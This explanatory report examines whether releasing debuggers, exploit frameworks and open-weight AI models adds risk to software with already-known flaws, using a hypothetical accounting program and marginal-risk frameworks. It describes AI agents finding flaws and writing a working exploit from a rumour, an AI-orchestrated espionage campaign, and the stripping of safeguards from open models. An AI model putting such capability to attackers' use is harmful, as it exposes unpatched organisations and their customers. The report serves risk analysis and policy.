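# Whether giving attackers a capable tool adds risk to a program with a known vulnerability

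## What are a known vulnerability, an exploit and a dual-use tool?

Most software contains mistakes, and a few of them let an outsider do things the owner never meant to allow. Security specialists call such a mistake a vulnerability. Programmers, testers and attackers study vulnerabilities with much the same tools: debuggers, fuzzers, collections of ready-made attack code and, more recently, AI models that can read and write programs. The release of a more capable tool tends to revive an old dispute about whether it makes anyone less safe, given that the vulnerability was already there. People on both sides use a few terms loosely, so those terms need to be defined first.

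### Flaws, exploits and patches

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) is a US body that has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability* defines the term as any set of conditions or behaviors that lets someone break a security policy, whether the owner has stated that policy or only implied it. A flaw that lets strangers read a company's payroll therefore counts even if the company has no written rule against it. Vulnerabilities can result from programming errors, careless settings, design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems, and changes in the environment around a program. The harm ranges from exposure of someone's private data to control of a whole computer to physical damage and injury.

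To use a vulnerability, an attacker needs an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that takes advantage of the flaw. Attackers often do not write their own. ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the US nonprofit MITRE, records that they download free exploits, adapt them, buy them from specialist companies or criminal marketplaces, and steal them from one another. One group in the catalogue, Ember Bear, took scripts for publicly disclosed vulnerabilities from public code repositories. The exploitation cost is the skill, time and money it takes to get from a vulnerability to a successful attack. It can be very high for the first person to attack a flaw but fall close to nothing after many others have done so.

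A known vulnerability is one that somebody has disclosed, usually together with a fix. Specialists also call it an n-day, where n is the number of days since disclosure. An unknown vulnerability, or zero-day, is one the software's maker doesn't know about, though an attacker may have known about it for years. Usage of "zero-day" varies enough that CERT/CC avoids the word in its own guidance. When a flaw is unknown, the software's owner has no patch to install, and an attacker has to discover the flaw or buy it from someone who did. Once it is known, neither of them has to discover it.

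Makers usually fix a vulnerability by releasing an update, or patch. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) stresses that the release comes in the middle of the process, because the fix still has to reach the machines that need it. The time between a fix becoming public and its reaching users is called the patch gap. It can be short for online services and software from app stores, since the provider can update most customers directly. With traditional software, each owner has to install the patch. Many devices with built-in software, such as internet-connected household equipment, may need new firmware or even a physical replacement, and the owner may never do either.

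Owners sometimes have good reason to delay a patch, because it can break the system it repairs and testing takes time. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives sample policies in *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), a guide to handling security risk alongside a company's other risks. In one, an internet provider must apply patches by a deadline but must also test them well so that they do not interrupt service. In another, a government agency allows 14 days to patch the most severe flaws on its most important systems. NIST invented these examples, so they do not show how fast real organizations patch, but they do show why some delay is ordinary practice.

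### An imagined program

This report uses a hypothetical accounting program, Tallyroom, as its running example. Ten thousand small firms run it, each on its own server. A researcher finds a flaw that lets a stranger read a firm's records without a password and reports it privately to the maker. Two months later, the maker publishes a description of the flaw and a patch on the same day.

Three months later, 6,000 firms have installed the patch and 4,000 have not. Some of the 4,000 have no employee responsible for installing patches, and others have put it off until the end of the accounting year. Of the unpatched installations, 3,000 can be reached from the internet, and the other 1,000 are on office networks that cannot. The records include customers' bank details, which criminals can sell. Nobody has yet published an exploit, though a specialist with enough time could write one.

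### What the tools do, and who uses them

A dual-use tool is one that serves both defenders and attackers. The oldest kind discussed here is the debugger, a program for looking inside other programs. The GNU Project's free, long-established debugger, *GDB*, shows what another program is doing while it runs or what it was doing when it crashed. The user can start the program under chosen conditions, stop it at a chosen point, examine its state, and change something to see what happens. Programmers do this to find the cause of a fault, which someone looking for a way to abuse the fault also wants to know. MITRE's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020), the part of the catalogue that covers tools, lists a group named Metador that used Microsoft's Console Debugger in some operations.

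A fuzzer finds errors in a program by feeding it many randomly generated inputs. Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016), which introduced a fuzzing service for open-source software, described some of these errors as hard to find by reading code, even for experienced developers. By May 2025, according to *OSS-Fuzz*, the project's own description, the service had helped people find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. An attacker who runs a fuzzer on the same software can find the same errors and has no reason to report them. A fuzzer matters less for Tallyroom, because fuzzers mostly help people discover flaws and Tallyroom's flaw is already public.

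An exploit framework is used at the next stage. The best known is Metasploit, which the security company Rapid7 maintains with a community of volunteers. Rapid7's *Metasploit Framework* describes it as a modular platform on which a user can write, test and run exploit code. Its main customers are penetration testers, whom organizations hire to break into their systems with permission and report how they did it. Testers want working exploits because a list of possible flaws shows little about which ones an intruder could use on a particular network with its particular settings. Rapid7's *Getting Started with Metasploit* lists three uses, which are finding, exploiting and validating vulnerabilities, and notes that contributors regularly add new modules.

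The module that lets a tester confirm a flaw is also a finished exploit. If someone wrote one for Tallyroom, an attacker would no longer need a specialist. MITRE distinguishes such tools from malware because their makers did not intend them for malicious use, but attackers use them anyway. Its catalogue lists CopyKittens, Magic Hound and Wizard Spider among the groups that have used Metasploit, and dozens of other groups that have used other publicly available tools. This is good evidence that attackers like public tools, but weaker evidence that the tools made the attacks possible, because the catalogue does not show what the same people would have done without them.

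The newest kind of dual-use tool is the open-weight AI model. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests, while others publish them, which makes the model open-weight. NTIA's *Background*, a chapter in a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, describes the consequences of publishing them. Anyone can adapt the model to new purposes, at far less cost than training one from scratch. They can also run it on their own or rented machines, which appeals to hospitals and banks with confidential data but leaves the developer unable to see misuse. The developer cannot withdraw the model after release. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released its model Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing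 system in which no single party controls the copies.

A capable AI model can help a defender understand or repair code, but it can also help an attacker. NTIA's *Public Safety* examines automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities as one of two public-safety risks, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. MITRE now lists AI with exploits and conventional tools among the capabilities that attackers acquire, and describes attackers as using it to outsource tasks such as researching a target or writing a basic script. An expert can use a debugger to find where to look, but must still do the thinking. A capable model can do some of that thinking, so it may help people who could have done little with a debugger. How much it helps them is an empirical question, and the answer changes with each generation of models.

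Attackers can use old tools alongside new ones. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it called the first orchestrated by AI. According to MITRE, the attackers also gathered open-source network scanners, password crackers and other penetration-testing software.

### Risk has more inputs than the flaw

In everyday speech a system with a hole in it is "at risk", and the hole and the risk sound like one thing. Security practice separates them. The standard US guidance, NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), treats risk as typically a function of two quantities: how much harm an event would do, and how likely the event is. The likelihood in turn has two parts. An assessor estimates first how likely someone is to attempt the attack within a stated period, say the next year, and then how likely an attempt is to cause harm. In the simplest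 version one multiplies:

risk = (chance of an attempt) × (chance that the attempt does harm) × (size of the harm)

Multiplying the factors is a simplification. The 2012 guidance deliberately prescribes no formula for combining them, and NIST's 2025 guide gives likelihood times impact as an example of a method. NIST also warns that risk assessments are often imprecise and depend on the assessor's judgment. The product is good enough for working out what a new tool changes, because it shows that the risk is zero if any factor is zero.

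The vulnerability is therefore one of four inputs that the 2025 guide requires to describe a risk: something of value, a threat to it, a weakness that the threat could use, and the consequence if it does. All 4,000 unpatched copies of Tallyroom have the weakness, but the risk differs a good deal from one copy to the next.

Risk depends partly on exposure. The 1,000 firms whose servers nobody can reach from the internet run the same flawed code as the other 3,000, but their risk is lower, though perhaps not nil, since someone inside the office might still try an attack. NIST gives a similar case, a stand-alone system with no network connection, as an example of a condition that lowers the likelihood of harm. Risk also depends on what the attacker stands to gain. A firm that installed Tallyroom for a trial and never entered any real customer data has a vulnerability but almost nothing to lose.

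For deliberate attacks, NIST bases likelihood on the attacker's intent, capability and targeting. Here, that means someone has to want the records, be able to get them, and choose this firm. A thief who wants bank details but cannot write, find or buy an exploit poses little danger to Tallyroom's users. A tool most directly affects capability. It changes who can use the flaw to get the records, while the flaw and the records stay the same.

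The factors also influence each other. According to NIST, attackers respond to defenses by changing their timing, methods or targets, and they tend to take the path of least resistance. If Tallyroom became easy to attack, some attackers might switch to it from other targets, where they would have done harm anyway. Counting every attack made with a tool as caused by the tool would then overstate the tool's effect.

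### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk from all sources after a tool is released. Marginal risk is the part of that total that the tool adds. The baseline is the situation without the tool. Uplift is the improvement in what a particular attacker can achieve with the tool, compared with the baseline.

Absolute risk can be high when marginal risk is low, and the reverse is also possible. "Marginal" here means "added", not "slight". Suppose that one kind of system suffers 1,000 break-ins a year, and that a new tool raises the number to 1,010. The absolute risk is high, but the tool has added only one percent to it. Suppose that another kind suffers two break-ins a year, and that the tool raises the number to 20. The total is still small, but the tool accounts for nine-tenths of it.

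These terms are now common in arguments over open-weight models. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, in a comment that NTIA quotes, define the marginal risk of such models as how much they increase risk relative to closed models or older technologies such as search engines. NTIA adopted a similar definition, partly to avoid imposing stricter rules on open models than on alternatives with the same balance of risks and benefits. But it cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another unsafe one. A release may add little risk even if the total risk is unacceptable.

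Suppose somebody releases a tool that can turn Tallyroom's published flaw into a working attack. One intuition is that the tool adds little risk, because the flaw was already public and the 3,000 servers were already open to attack. The opposite intuition is that it adds a lot, since most of those firms had escaped attack only because exploiting the flaw took skill, time and money, which the tool makes unnecessary.

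## What does the marginal-risk argument say, and where can it fail?

People who think that a tool adds little to an already public flaw can set out their reasoning in three premises:

1. The flaw exists whether or not anyone releases the tool.
2. Attackers already have comparable means of exploiting it.
3. Defenders get the tool too.

They conclude that the release adds little risk. A simple equation shows how the parts fit together:

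added harm = (harm from attacks that happen only because of the tool) − (harm that defenders prevent only because of the tool)

If attackers already have comparable means, few attacks depend on the tool, so it adds little harm. If defenders also gain from the tool, the harm they prevent offsets some or all of the harm it adds. Because the flaw exists independently of the tool, attackers don't need the tool to create it, but their attacks may depend on the tool in other ways.

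### What would make each premise false

A known vulnerability exists independently of the tool almost by definition. Tallyroom's servers had the flaw before anyone thought of releasing a tool. The premise that the flaw is independent would be false for a tool that introduced new flaws into programs, and NTIA warns that building an open model into an application can unintentionally make that application vulnerable. But that problem affects companies that adopt the model, and Tallyroom's users have not adopted it.

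The bigger problem is that the flaw is only one input to the risk, so the premise can be true and still support very little. Anyone who concludes that the risk was already there because the flaw was already there is assuming that the other inputs were already at their maximum.

The premise that attackers already have comparable means holds for a specialist, who could write a Tallyroom exploit today, but not for a thief who cannot write, find or buy one. It fails if many such thieves want the records and lack only the means. It can also fail if the tool greatly reduces the time and skill an attack takes. A method that takes an expert three weeks and one that takes anybody an hour may end in the same break-in, but it would be odd to call them comparable.

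A new tool can add substantial risk even when people could already cause the same harm with an older one. People used Photoshop to make fake sexual images for years before AI image generators existed, but Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, judged that open-weight image models posed considerable marginal risk. Once somebody has adapted such a model to depict particular people and shared it, non-experts can produce the images much more easily than they could with Photoshop.

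Defenders' access to a tool is easy to check, but it prevents harm only if they use the tool on the right machines before the attackers do. Tallyroom's maker has already fixed the flaw, so defenders no longer need a model to find or fix it. The 4,000 unpatched firms still need to install the patch. A tool that helped those firms test and install patches faster would make the premise true for Tallyroom. A tool that only wrote exploits mostly would not, although a hired tester might use it to convince an owner who kept putting the patch off.

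Someone who grants all the premises still has to say what "little" added risk means. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. By that measure, a tool that raised attacks on all small-business software by 1% could easily do more harm than one that doubled the attacks on Tallyroom.

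### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and their 23 co-authors turned the comparison into a six-step procedure. It draws on threat modeling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. The group came from universities, nonprofits and companies, including Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, some of which publish or host open models. They thought the debate over open models had become contentious partly because earlier studies had analyzed different parts of the problem under different assumptions.

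The analyst first defines the threat: what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and who is likely to do it, since a lone hacker and a state agency have different methods and resources. The analyst then assesses the existing risk, meaning how much of this misuse happens without open models, and the existing defenses, which include technical measures such as spam filters and legal ones such as criminal penalties.

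The analyst looks for evidence of marginal risk only after that. An open model may provide only information that anyone can read on Wikipedia. It may add threats that existing defenses already handle, such as fraudulent emails that a filter catches whether a person or a model wrote them. Or it may add more than those defenses can handle, such as more illegal material than the police can investigate. The analyst can also use a different baseline, such as releasing the same model only through the developer's servers. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that this kind of closed release is safe, because its safeguards can fail too.

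The fifth step is ease of defense, or how easily new or improved measures could counter the added risk. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve and how cheap they will become to run.

Kapoor and colleagues scored seven earlier studies of different misuses against these steps and found six of them incomplete. The one on cybersecurity was a 2023 report by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues on the open release of highly capable models. It discussed malware creation in broad terms, did not clearly identify the attackers, and gave no evidence that open models had contributed to actual incidents. Kapoor and colleagues note that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. Such a study does not show on its own that open models increase the risk, but its gaps are not evidence that the added risk is small.

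### Fuzzers and Metasploit as precedents

In the same paper, Kapoor and colleagues work through a cybersecurity example, using models to find vulnerabilities automatically, and conclude that the marginal risk from the open models of the time was low.

The researchers relied heavily on precedent. People had long used fuzzers to find flaws, Metasploit could help in the search, and sophisticated attackers often used automated tools already. Defenders could run the same tools first, build security in layers so that one hole did not expose everything, and pay outsiders to report flaws. The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search for flaws with open models. Sellers on the dark web advertised products for this, but it was unclear whether those products used open models.

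They also tested an open model, Llama 2, and a closed one, ChatGPT, on code that contained a recently disclosed vulnerability, and both identified it. A single piece of code is little evidence of how either model would do on a large program. But the test does show why a closed model's developer would struggle to stop this kind of misuse, because an honest programmer would send exactly the same request.

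The low estimate depended on three assumptions: defenders would continue to have better access to the best detection tools, including those based on open models; they would invest in using them; and the balance between attack and defense would not change dramatically as models improved. These assumptions were plausible in February 2024, but the last was a forecast about models that did not yet exist, and Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as models and defenses did. Their estimate is evidence about models of Llama 2's generation and supports few conclusions about today's models.

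The estimate is also for finding flaws, and Tallyroom's flaw is already known. Kapoor and colleagues note that creating malware "requires separate analysis" and complain that researchers often lump different cyber threats together. Exploiting a known flaw needs its own analysis for the same reason. The table compares their answers with the ones that would apply to Tallyroom.

| Step | Finding flaws with open models, early 2024 (Kapoor and colleagues) | Exploiting Tallyroom's known flaw |
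|---|---|---|
| Threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states search software for flaws | Thieves want bank details but cannot write an exploit |
| Existing risk | Sophisticated attackers already use automated tools | A specialist could attack, but nobody has published an exploit |
| Existing defenses | Layered security, defenders' own searches, rewards for reporting flaws | A patch, which 4,000 firms have not installed |
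| Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Depends on how many thieves could attack only with the tool |
| Ease of defense | Models can improve fuzzers and help explain malware | Depends on how fast the 4,000 firms can patch, especially the 3,000 whose servers are reachable from the internet |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep better tools and invest in them | Nobody else would soon have published an exploit |

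The biggest difference between unknown and known flaws is that a defender who finds an unknown flaw first can repair it before any attacker hears of it. With a known flaw, attackers and defenders start from the same public description, and the result depends on who acts sooner. Metasploit is the closer precedent for Tallyroom because its modules exploit known flaws, but the paper cites it as a tool that helps people find flaws.

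So the low estimate does not carry over to Tallyroom, though a proper estimate might also be low. Suppose a volunteer was going to publish a Metasploit module for the flaw two weeks later, and it would be as easy to use as the new tool. The tool would then add roughly two weeks of attacks. If nobody was ever going to publish a module, the tool would add every attack the thieves made with it until the last firm had patched.

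### What the framework cannot do

Kapoor and colleagues list three limits of their framework. It offers no way to weigh the added risk of a release against its added benefits, or against what people lose if the developer keeps the model closed. It covers known kinds of misuse, so an analyst who followed it perfectly could still miss a danger nobody had imagined. And it can identify where groups need to coordinate, such as model developers and the platforms where users share harmful images, but it cannot make them do so.

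For Tallyroom, the argument's omission of benefits matters more than unforeseen dangers, because the misuse is familiar. Two people could agree on how many break-ins a tool would add and still disagree about whether to release it if they weigh its benefits differently.

The researchers used "marginal risk" to mean the risk of open models compared with closed models and with other technology such as the internet. They clarified this after some readers took the term to mean that the risk was slight, and one cited a company that had lost $25 million to a faked video of an executive. The researchers agreed that people should assess the risk in advance. They also repeated their comparison with fuzzers, which they thought had mainly helped defenders, but added that open models would do the same only if people invested in it.

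### How the standard spread

The US government took up the comparison within months. An executive order of October 2023 had called for a study of open-weight models, and NTIA collected 332 public comments for the resulting *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024). The commenters generally agreed that marginal risk was the right thing to assess. They included companies with a stake in open models, such as Meta and GitHub, but also civil-society groups such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

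NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater for models with widely available weights than for closed models of the same class. It had to be greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models. It also had to come from future releases and go beyond the risk from models whose weights were already public.

These conditions suit the question NTIA had to answer, whether to restrict the release of weights, but they give strange results for other questions. Suppose an open model and a closed one could each turn Tallyroom's flaw into an attack at the same price. The open model's marginal risk would then be zero by NTIA's definition, even though the two models together had put the firms' records within a thief's reach. The condition about future releases has a different problem, since each new release raises the baseline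 for the next. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls that kind of comparison "a slippery slope".

NTIA found the marginal cybersecurity risk of open models unclear and thought it probably varied with the type of attack and the attackers' existing abilities. Poorly resourced attackers had been gaining easier access to tools and exploits for years, so open models might only continue the trend. Hackers who were content with their current methods might not bother to learn new ones. But groups that attack often enough to have good training data could adapt a published model to their needs, and a larger volume of attacks could overwhelm law enforcement. Even if open models only continue the trend, they may still add risk by making attacks easier than they already are.

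NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act. It also acknowledged that the evidence to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had released a model with the dangerous capability, and nobody can recall published weights. Even a perfect forecast of what models will be able to do would not be enough, according to a passage of the report quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), because "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult."

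Six months later, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk was the right way to evaluate open releases. Its examples come from outside software security. In early studies, people with access to chatbots from 2023 obtained information related to bioweapons at about the same rate as people with only the internet. Open image generators, by contrast, had significantly increased the creation of sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults.

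The review made its endorsement conditional on a company or regulator first deciding how much total risk it will tolerate, because otherwise a long series of small additions could lead to an unacceptable total. It also reported that most research at the time did not evaluate the marginal risk of open models, so the consensus was only about what to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the idea weaker support. It presents marginal risk as "one approach" and describes estimates of a model's effects after release as complex and dependent on context.

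AI developers also adopted the standard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls their use of it widespread and inconsistent, with baselines that include human performance and competitors' models. Developers do not always say how much added risk is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one company for setting its limit at "material uplift" beyond public research and tools without defining "material".

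Much of the evidence needed to estimate marginal risk is still missing for open-weight models. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite Kapoor's group and say that it remains unclear how much risk open models will add compared with closed ones. They also read the technical documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families released in 2025. Only the documentation for OpenAI's gpt-oss reported tests of what the model could do after someone had deliberately retrained it for harm. The other developers may have run such tests without reporting them. Without the results, outsiders cannot tell what an attacker could do with those models, so they cannot work out how much the models add to what the attacker could do without them.

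*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on what attackers can already do without the model. Tse and colleagues wrote it for Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. They think a model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities "already cheap and accessible elsewhere." This is a better test than asking only whether some older tool could do the job, because it includes price. An expensive specialist who could attack Tallyroom would not count as an alternative for the thief.

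Tse and colleagues also explain why a developer should not judge an unskilled attacker by what that attacker can do alone. A professional team can strip the safeguards from an open model and publish the altered version for anyone to download. They therefore want developers to test what a well-resourced group could get the model to do, and to set lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones.

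They complain that most evaluations still don't systematically measure models against a baseline. Their source is the January 2025 review, so this is an older finding, not a new count of evaluations. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) is an exception. It first estimates the risk assuming attackers make no significant use of AI, then estimates how much AI adds. In one of its scenarios, which is close to Tallyroom's situation, a criminal group breaks into a small company through a flaw in internet-facing software and demands a ransom.

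## Can a tool create a vulnerability, or only find and exploit one?

A report of a "new vulnerability" in Tallyroom could mean four things. A programmer may have just written faulty code. Somebody may have just noticed a fault in code that is ten years old. Specialists may have thought a fault harmless until one of them showed that it exposes the firms' records. Or thieves may have begun to use a fault to steal the records. The program gains a flaw only when somebody writes or changes its code, so in the last three cases the flaw was already there.

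If a tool doesn't change a program's code, the program's flaws therefore exist whether or not anyone releases the tool. But some tools write code, and in cryptography it is less obvious that a weakness exists before anyone has the resources to exploit it.

### Four events and their dates

CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* compares several research models in which a flaw's creation, discovery, disclosure, fix and first exploit are separate events. Their order can vary. In a zero-day attack, for example, the exploit comes before the fix.

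Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, searched public records for key dates in the history of 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. They could date the disclosure of 98% of the flaws but the discovery of fewer than 10%, and they found a dated public exploit for 36.4%. They could not date when any of the flaws was introduced, because the records list the affected versions, not the day someone wrote the code.

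In their first measurement, one data collector had logged the publication of exploits as exploitation, which produced 40% of the exploitation dates. A published exploit proves that a flaw can be exploited, but attackers may never have used it on a victim.

### What a debugger changes

Suppose a researcher runs a copy of Tallyroom under a debugger, pauses it as it opens a firm's records, and sees that it never asked for a password. The debugger may alter the running copy in memory, for example to make it pause, but the program on the disk stays the same unless the researcher deliberately saves a change. The firms' 10,000 servers are unaffected either way. Only the researcher's knowledge has changed. Any new flaw a programmer then adds while editing the code comes from the edit rather than the debugger.

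AI models that search for flaws also leave the code unchanged, though a jump in reports can make it look as if the code got worse. Willison (2026) quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone. The project received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and over 40 in a single month of 2026, of which about three-quarters contained something worth looking at. People with AI tools were probably finding flaws that had built up over the years, since rclone's code is unlikely to have suddenly become that much worse.

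Some of the flaws discovered in 2026 are much older than the models. One in the operating system OpenBSD went unnoticed for 27 years until April, according to Shapshak (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos breaks the cybersecurity myth*. The startup AISLE used AI models to find 12 unknown vulnerabilities in the encryption library OpenSSL, and profserious, in *The 'Mythos Moment'*, traces some of them to code from the 1990s.

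### Heartbleed before and after disclosure

OpenSSL had also contained Heartbleed, a flaw that let strangers read private data from a server's memory, potentially including passwords and encryption keys. According to *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, the faulty code entered OpenSSL on December 31, 2011, and reached users in a release on March 14, 2012. The project disclosed the flaw on April 7, 2014, almost 25 months after that release. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that between 24% and 55% of popular websites with encrypted connections were vulnerable at first.

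An affected server was as vulnerable to Heartbleed in 2013 as on the day the flaw was disclosed. But the researchers found no attempt to exploit it before April 7, 2014, in network traffic they had stored from several sites, including a US national laboratory. The first attempt came 21 hours and 29 minutes after disclosure. By the end of the month they had counted 5,948 attempts from 692 machines, though about two-thirds came from a single popular service that scanned servers for the flaw.

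The stored traffic covered only parts of the two years. It makes widespread scanning in those periods very unlikely, but a careful attacker with a few targets could have escaped notice. EFF, a digital-rights group, investigated two reports of earlier attacks. It found that harmless scanning software might explain one, and called the other "much more troubling". Somebody may therefore have used Heartbleed before the public heard of it.

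### Degrees of "known"

Some people knew about Heartbleed before it became public on April 7. Neel Mehta of Google found it on March 21, and Google repaired its servers that day. The internet company Cloudflare heard on March 31, a day before OpenSSL's developers. The security firm Codenomicon found the flaw independently on April 2. Several Linux distributions got less than a day's warning, while Ubuntu and Cisco learned of it along with the public.

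A flaw can be known to one company and unknown to the next. CERT/CC's *CVD Case Substates* deals with this by recording separately whether the maker knows of a flaw and whether a fix is ready. How much work remains for an outside attacker depends on how much information about the flaw has leaked or become public.

| What the attacker has | What the attacker still has to work out |
|---|---|
| A rumour that a program has a certain kind of flaw | Where the flaw is and how to use it |
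| A fix in the program's public code | Which change repairs a flaw, what the flaw was and how to use it |
| An advisory that describes the flaw | How to turn the description into a working exploit |
| A public exploit | Which targets are still unpatched |

Tallyroom's flaw is at the advisory stage, since the maker published a description and a patch together. In open-source projects, the fix often becomes public before the advisory. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) says Firefox's developers put fixes into the browser's public code before they released the update. They usually announced the flaws with the update, but sometimes weeks later. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) found the same order in about 86% of the timelines it studied.

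For years this order did little harm, because few people had the skill and patience to work out the flaw from its fix. PentesterLab (2026), which trains security testers, argues that the resulting delay is disappearing. Understanding a fix once took experience and hours of reading, but a model can explain one in seconds and try again at almost no cost if it gets the explanation wrong.

### A rumour as a starting point

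A rumour of a flaw may now be enough for an AI tool to find and exploit it. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes a flaw in cohttp, a web library for the programming language OCaml. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist, received a private report of the flaw in August 2026. Before studying it in detail, he pointed an AI agent at the affected code and told it roughly what kind of problem to look for. The agent, running on the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, found several related flaws and produced a working exploit against a local server in under a minute.

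He then posted the fix publicly so that other developers could review it. Review normally takes a few days, and a release follows a week or two later. Within about ten minutes, his website was receiving probes that matched the flaw. He concluded that embargoes, which keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, no longer give defenders much time.

This is a single case with a good hint, which identified both the code and the type of fault. Someone would have to run the same agent on the same code without the hint to measure how much it helped. The probes came after the fix was public, so they are evidence about published fixes rather than rumours. Their timing suggests that somebody was watching for his fix but doesn't prove it, because automated scans for common flaws reach many websites anyway.

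If an agent can find a flaw from a sentence of gossip, as in the cohttp case, an unpublished flaw may now be only slightly harder to attack than one with an advisory. But the flaw was in cohttp before anyone gossiped about it, and the agent did not change the library's code.

### Minor flaws that matter together

A tool only makes Tallyroom's published flaw, which already exists, easier to find and exploit. Generalizing from cases like these can understate the effect of making vulnerabilities easier to find and exploit.

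Suppose Tallyroom has two further flaws. Neither flaw alone lets a stranger read records, so the maker rates both as minor and puts off repairing them until next year. A stranger could get in by combining them, but a specialist would need months to work out how. By CERT/CC's definition, the vulnerability already exists because the set of conditions is complete. Waiting was reasonable only because nobody was likely to spend months on the problem. If a tool cut that work to an afternoon, waiting would become a bad decision even though the code had not changed.

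PentesterLab discusses a case from July 2026 in which people combined two limited bugs, both found by an AI system, to take control of a server running GitLab, a widely used platform for storing code. Combining the bugs still required substantial human research. PentesterLab wonders whether such attacks will become more common, because with AI it takes less effort to keep working on bugs that people would once have abandoned.

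### When security depends on the cost of computing

The "only lowers costs" description fits encryption even less well. An attacker with unlimited computing power could break most schemes by trying every possible key, so designers call a scheme secure if even the easiest attack needs more computing power than anyone can get. A scheme can therefore become insecure as attackers gain computing power, even if its design stays the same. US export rules once limited some encryption keys to 512 bits, which the National Security Agency could break but most others could not. By the early 2010s, anyone could break one with about $100 of rented computing.

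A better algorithm has the same effect as cheaper computers. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. Researchers had found the attack using the model Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Hacker News (2026), it reduced the expected work of recovering a key in HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The attack also weakened the two larger versions, but they remained impractical to attack.

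HAWK was a candidate for a US standard, and the attack affected no production system. HAWK's keys would have had to double in size to regain their strength, which CyberScoop reports would have removed much of the scheme's appeal. According to the newsletter Qtonic Quantum, HAWK was withdrawn 17 hours after the public announcement, though its designers had known of the attack since June. The scheme had been open to public attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review.

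HAWK was always weak in one sense, because the shortcut was always there in the mathematics. But no attacker could have used the shortcut until somebody found it. Risk depends on what attackers can do, so for estimating risk it is more useful to say that HAWK became weak when somebody found the shortcut.

A bigger scare followed on November 30, when Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results that an internal Claude model had found. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Many of the newest encryption standards rely on them because certain lattice problems seem hard even for quantum computers. One paper describes a new quantum attack, while the other three support the security of lattice-based systems, according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

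CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the judgment of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers. The attack is important because of how the number of operations it needs grows with n, the size of each structured component in a scheme. If an attack needs about 2 to the power of some multiple of n operations, doubling n doubles the exponent. For the new attack, with the number of components fixed, the exponent is roughly a multiple of (log₂ n)², which rises from 64 to 81, or by about 27%, when n goes from 256 to 512. Making the components bigger therefore adds much less security than cryptographers had believed.

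The computation an attack needs can grow slowly and still be enormous from the start. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of what this attack needs against the smallest versions of the two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are already far out of reach. The standards also keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components, so they do not scale in the way the attack exploits most.

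The panel found that the standards remain sound and recommended continuing the move to them. It expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but it is not yet known whether an improved attack would make the standards easier to break. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advises organizations that use the standards to change nothing for now, because switching in a hurry makes mistakes more likely. He also thinks cryptographers should reassess the strength of the keys.

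A model found a new attack on HAWK and another on the two standards. A new attack weakens a scheme in practice only if it requires less computation than the best attack already known. The attack on HAWK does, but the one on the standards so far does not.

### Tools that add flaws

Some tools create vulnerabilities because they have flaws of their own. Virus Bulletin's *Security vendors should embrace those hunting bugs in their products* (2016) pointed out that the people who write security software also make mistakes, and that an attacker may get in through the product meant to keep attackers out.

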